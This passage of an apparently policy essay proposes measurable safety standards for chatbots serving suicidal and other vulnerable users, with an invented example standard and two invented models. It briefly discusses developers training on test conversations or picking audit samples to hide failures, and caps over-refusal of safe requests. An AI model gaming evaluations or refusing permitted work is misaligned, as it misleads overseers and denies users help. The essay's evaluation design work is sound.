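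The same cap would barely constrain a small company. A companion app with 100,000 messages a week might receive 50 from people with suicidal thoughts and could fail on all of them without exceeding the cap. The weekly total also depends on an uncertain estimate of the group's size.

The third form would require a company to keep searching for failures, by replaying conversations, running simulated users and reading complaints, and to fix what it finds within a set time. Only this form covers situations nobody has listed. It resembles the safety engineering principle that a company must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. But a company that searches badly would find little and appear to comply, so outsiders would have to search as well. Clinicians and families could submit conversations through a channel modelled on Anthropic's reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks.

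The forms work best together. A group cap suits the release decision because a developer can test against it beforehand. The weekly total is more useful as an alarm after release, when the developer knows its real traffic. New groups found through the required search can be added to the cap.

Whichever form a regulator chooses, the limit should be a fixed number. European transport rules require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, and AI developers often compare a new model with their previous one or a competitor's in a similar way. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such comparisons can let risk rise unnoticed. If each new model were 10% worse than the last, a change too small for most tests to detect, the failure rate would nearly double after seven releases.

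### An illustrative standard

The following standard is invented, and its numbers are only examples. A reply counts as a serious failure if it makes serious harm to the user more likely, including by leaving out help that the situation clearly called for.

| Element | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Groups | People with suicidal thoughts, people with delusions or mania, people dependent on the chatbot, and people describing urgent medical symptoms |
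| Languages | English, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili, each with its own score |
| Conversation length | One message, and a conversation of at least 100 turns |
| System prompt | With the developer's own system prompt, and with none |
| Sample size | 1,000 conversations for each combination of the above |
| Limit for groups | Upper confidence limit below 2% in every combination |
| Limit for all traffic | At most 10 serious failures per 100,000 replayed messages |
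| Limit on caution | The model refuses at most 5% of similar but safe requests |
| Check after release | The same graders assess real conversations within 30 days, and the company restricts or withdraws the model where it exceeds a limit |

Four groups, four languages, two lengths and two system prompt settings make 64 combinations. At 1,000 conversations each, that is 64,000 conversations, not much more than the 50,000 that Transluce simulated. To keep the overall chance of wrongly passing any combination at 5%, each one is allowed 1/64 of that, or about 0.08%. A combination then passes with up to seven failures in 1,000. Even with no failures, the upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be 0.7%.

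A developer would need a model much better than the limit to be confident of passing. A model with a true failure rate of about 0.2% in every combination would have a 95% chance of passing all 64. Adding children as a fifth group would raise the number of combinations to 80 and lower the allowed failures from seven to six.

The grader's accuracy matters even more. A false-alarm rate of 1% would make even a perfect model fail, so people would have to read every flagged conversation, about 640 in the whole test, and a sample of the unflagged ones.

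The test without a system prompt would probably be the hardest to pass. In Anthropic's tests of whole conversations, Fable 5 did much worse without a system prompt than with the claude.ai prompt, although Anthropic's measure also counts lapses that might not be serious under this standard. The requirement is still worth keeping, because companion apps that other firms build on the model don't get the developer's prompt automatically.

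A 2% limit is also far from safe, since on a very large service it would still allow thousands of bad replies a day to people with suicidal thoughts. A regulator could start at 2% and lower the limit as the tests improve.

### Two invented models

Suppose we run the test on two models. Model A resists 99% of jailbreaks and Model B resists 97%. The table shows their serious failures. Each row except the first covers 1,000 conversations.

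| Test | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All traffic, a million replayed messages | 20 | 30 |
| Suicidal thoughts, English, one message, with system prompt | 0 | 1 |
| Suicidal thoughts, English, 100 turns, no system prompt | 1 | 2 |
| Suicidal thoughts, Swahili, 100 turns, no system prompt | 90 | 3 |
| Each of the other 61 combinations | At most 2 | At most 2 |

Model A is better on average and against attackers, so a standard based only on those two results would favor it. It fails the illustrative standard because its failure rate in Swahili could be as high as about 12%. Model B passes because its worst result, three failures, gives an upper limit of about 1.3%.

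The replay could hardly have revealed the problem. If 2% of the messages from people with suicidal thoughts are in Swahili, a million messages would include about ten such messages, and Model A would fail on about one.

It is less obvious that releasing Model B would be better. On a service with a billion messages a day, about 10,000 would come from Swahili speakers with suicidal thoughts. If the test rates held, Model A would fail on 900 of these messages and Model B on 30. Over the rest of the traffic, Model B would produce about 10,900 more serious failures a day than Model A. Model B would therefore do less harm overall only if a bad reply to one of these Swahili speakers did, on average, over 12 times as much harm as a bad reply to someone else. That could well be true, since these users are suicidal. Even if it isn't, a regulator might prefer Model B because it thinks no group should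 bear so much more risk than others.

Rather than give up, Model A's developer could train the model on Swahili crisis conversations, or pass such conversations to people who speak the language, and then repeat the test. The new test would need fresh conversations, because a model may learn the old ones. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues have withheld some of their prompts for this reason.

### Who would hold the data

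The developer holds most of the information the standard needs. It can measure how large each group is, as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude's traffic, and check its forecasts against real conversations after release. OpenAI acknowledges that developers have better access to realistic conversations than outside auditors do. Companies that build apps on the model would have to run the check after release on the conversations in those apps.

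Developers should not have access to the test conversations, since they could train on them. An independent body could keep the conversations secret, as MLCommons does with half of its AILuminate prompts. It would also need speakers of each language tested, and clinicians to check the graders.

An outside assessor would have to choose the sample for the check after release, because a developer that chose its own could leave out the worst conversations. The conversations could stay on the developer's computers, where the assessor would run the graders and take away only the counts. This would reduce the intrusion on people who wrote about suicide in private but not remove it, since someone would still have to read the flagged conversations.

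An assessor must also be free to report bad findings. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in many supposedly external audits, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope, and may be able to block publication. They cite proposals for shared funding, for regulators to assign auditors in rotation, and for a legal right to publish critical findings. Someone other than the developer also needs to set the limit. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, and manufacturers must meet it.
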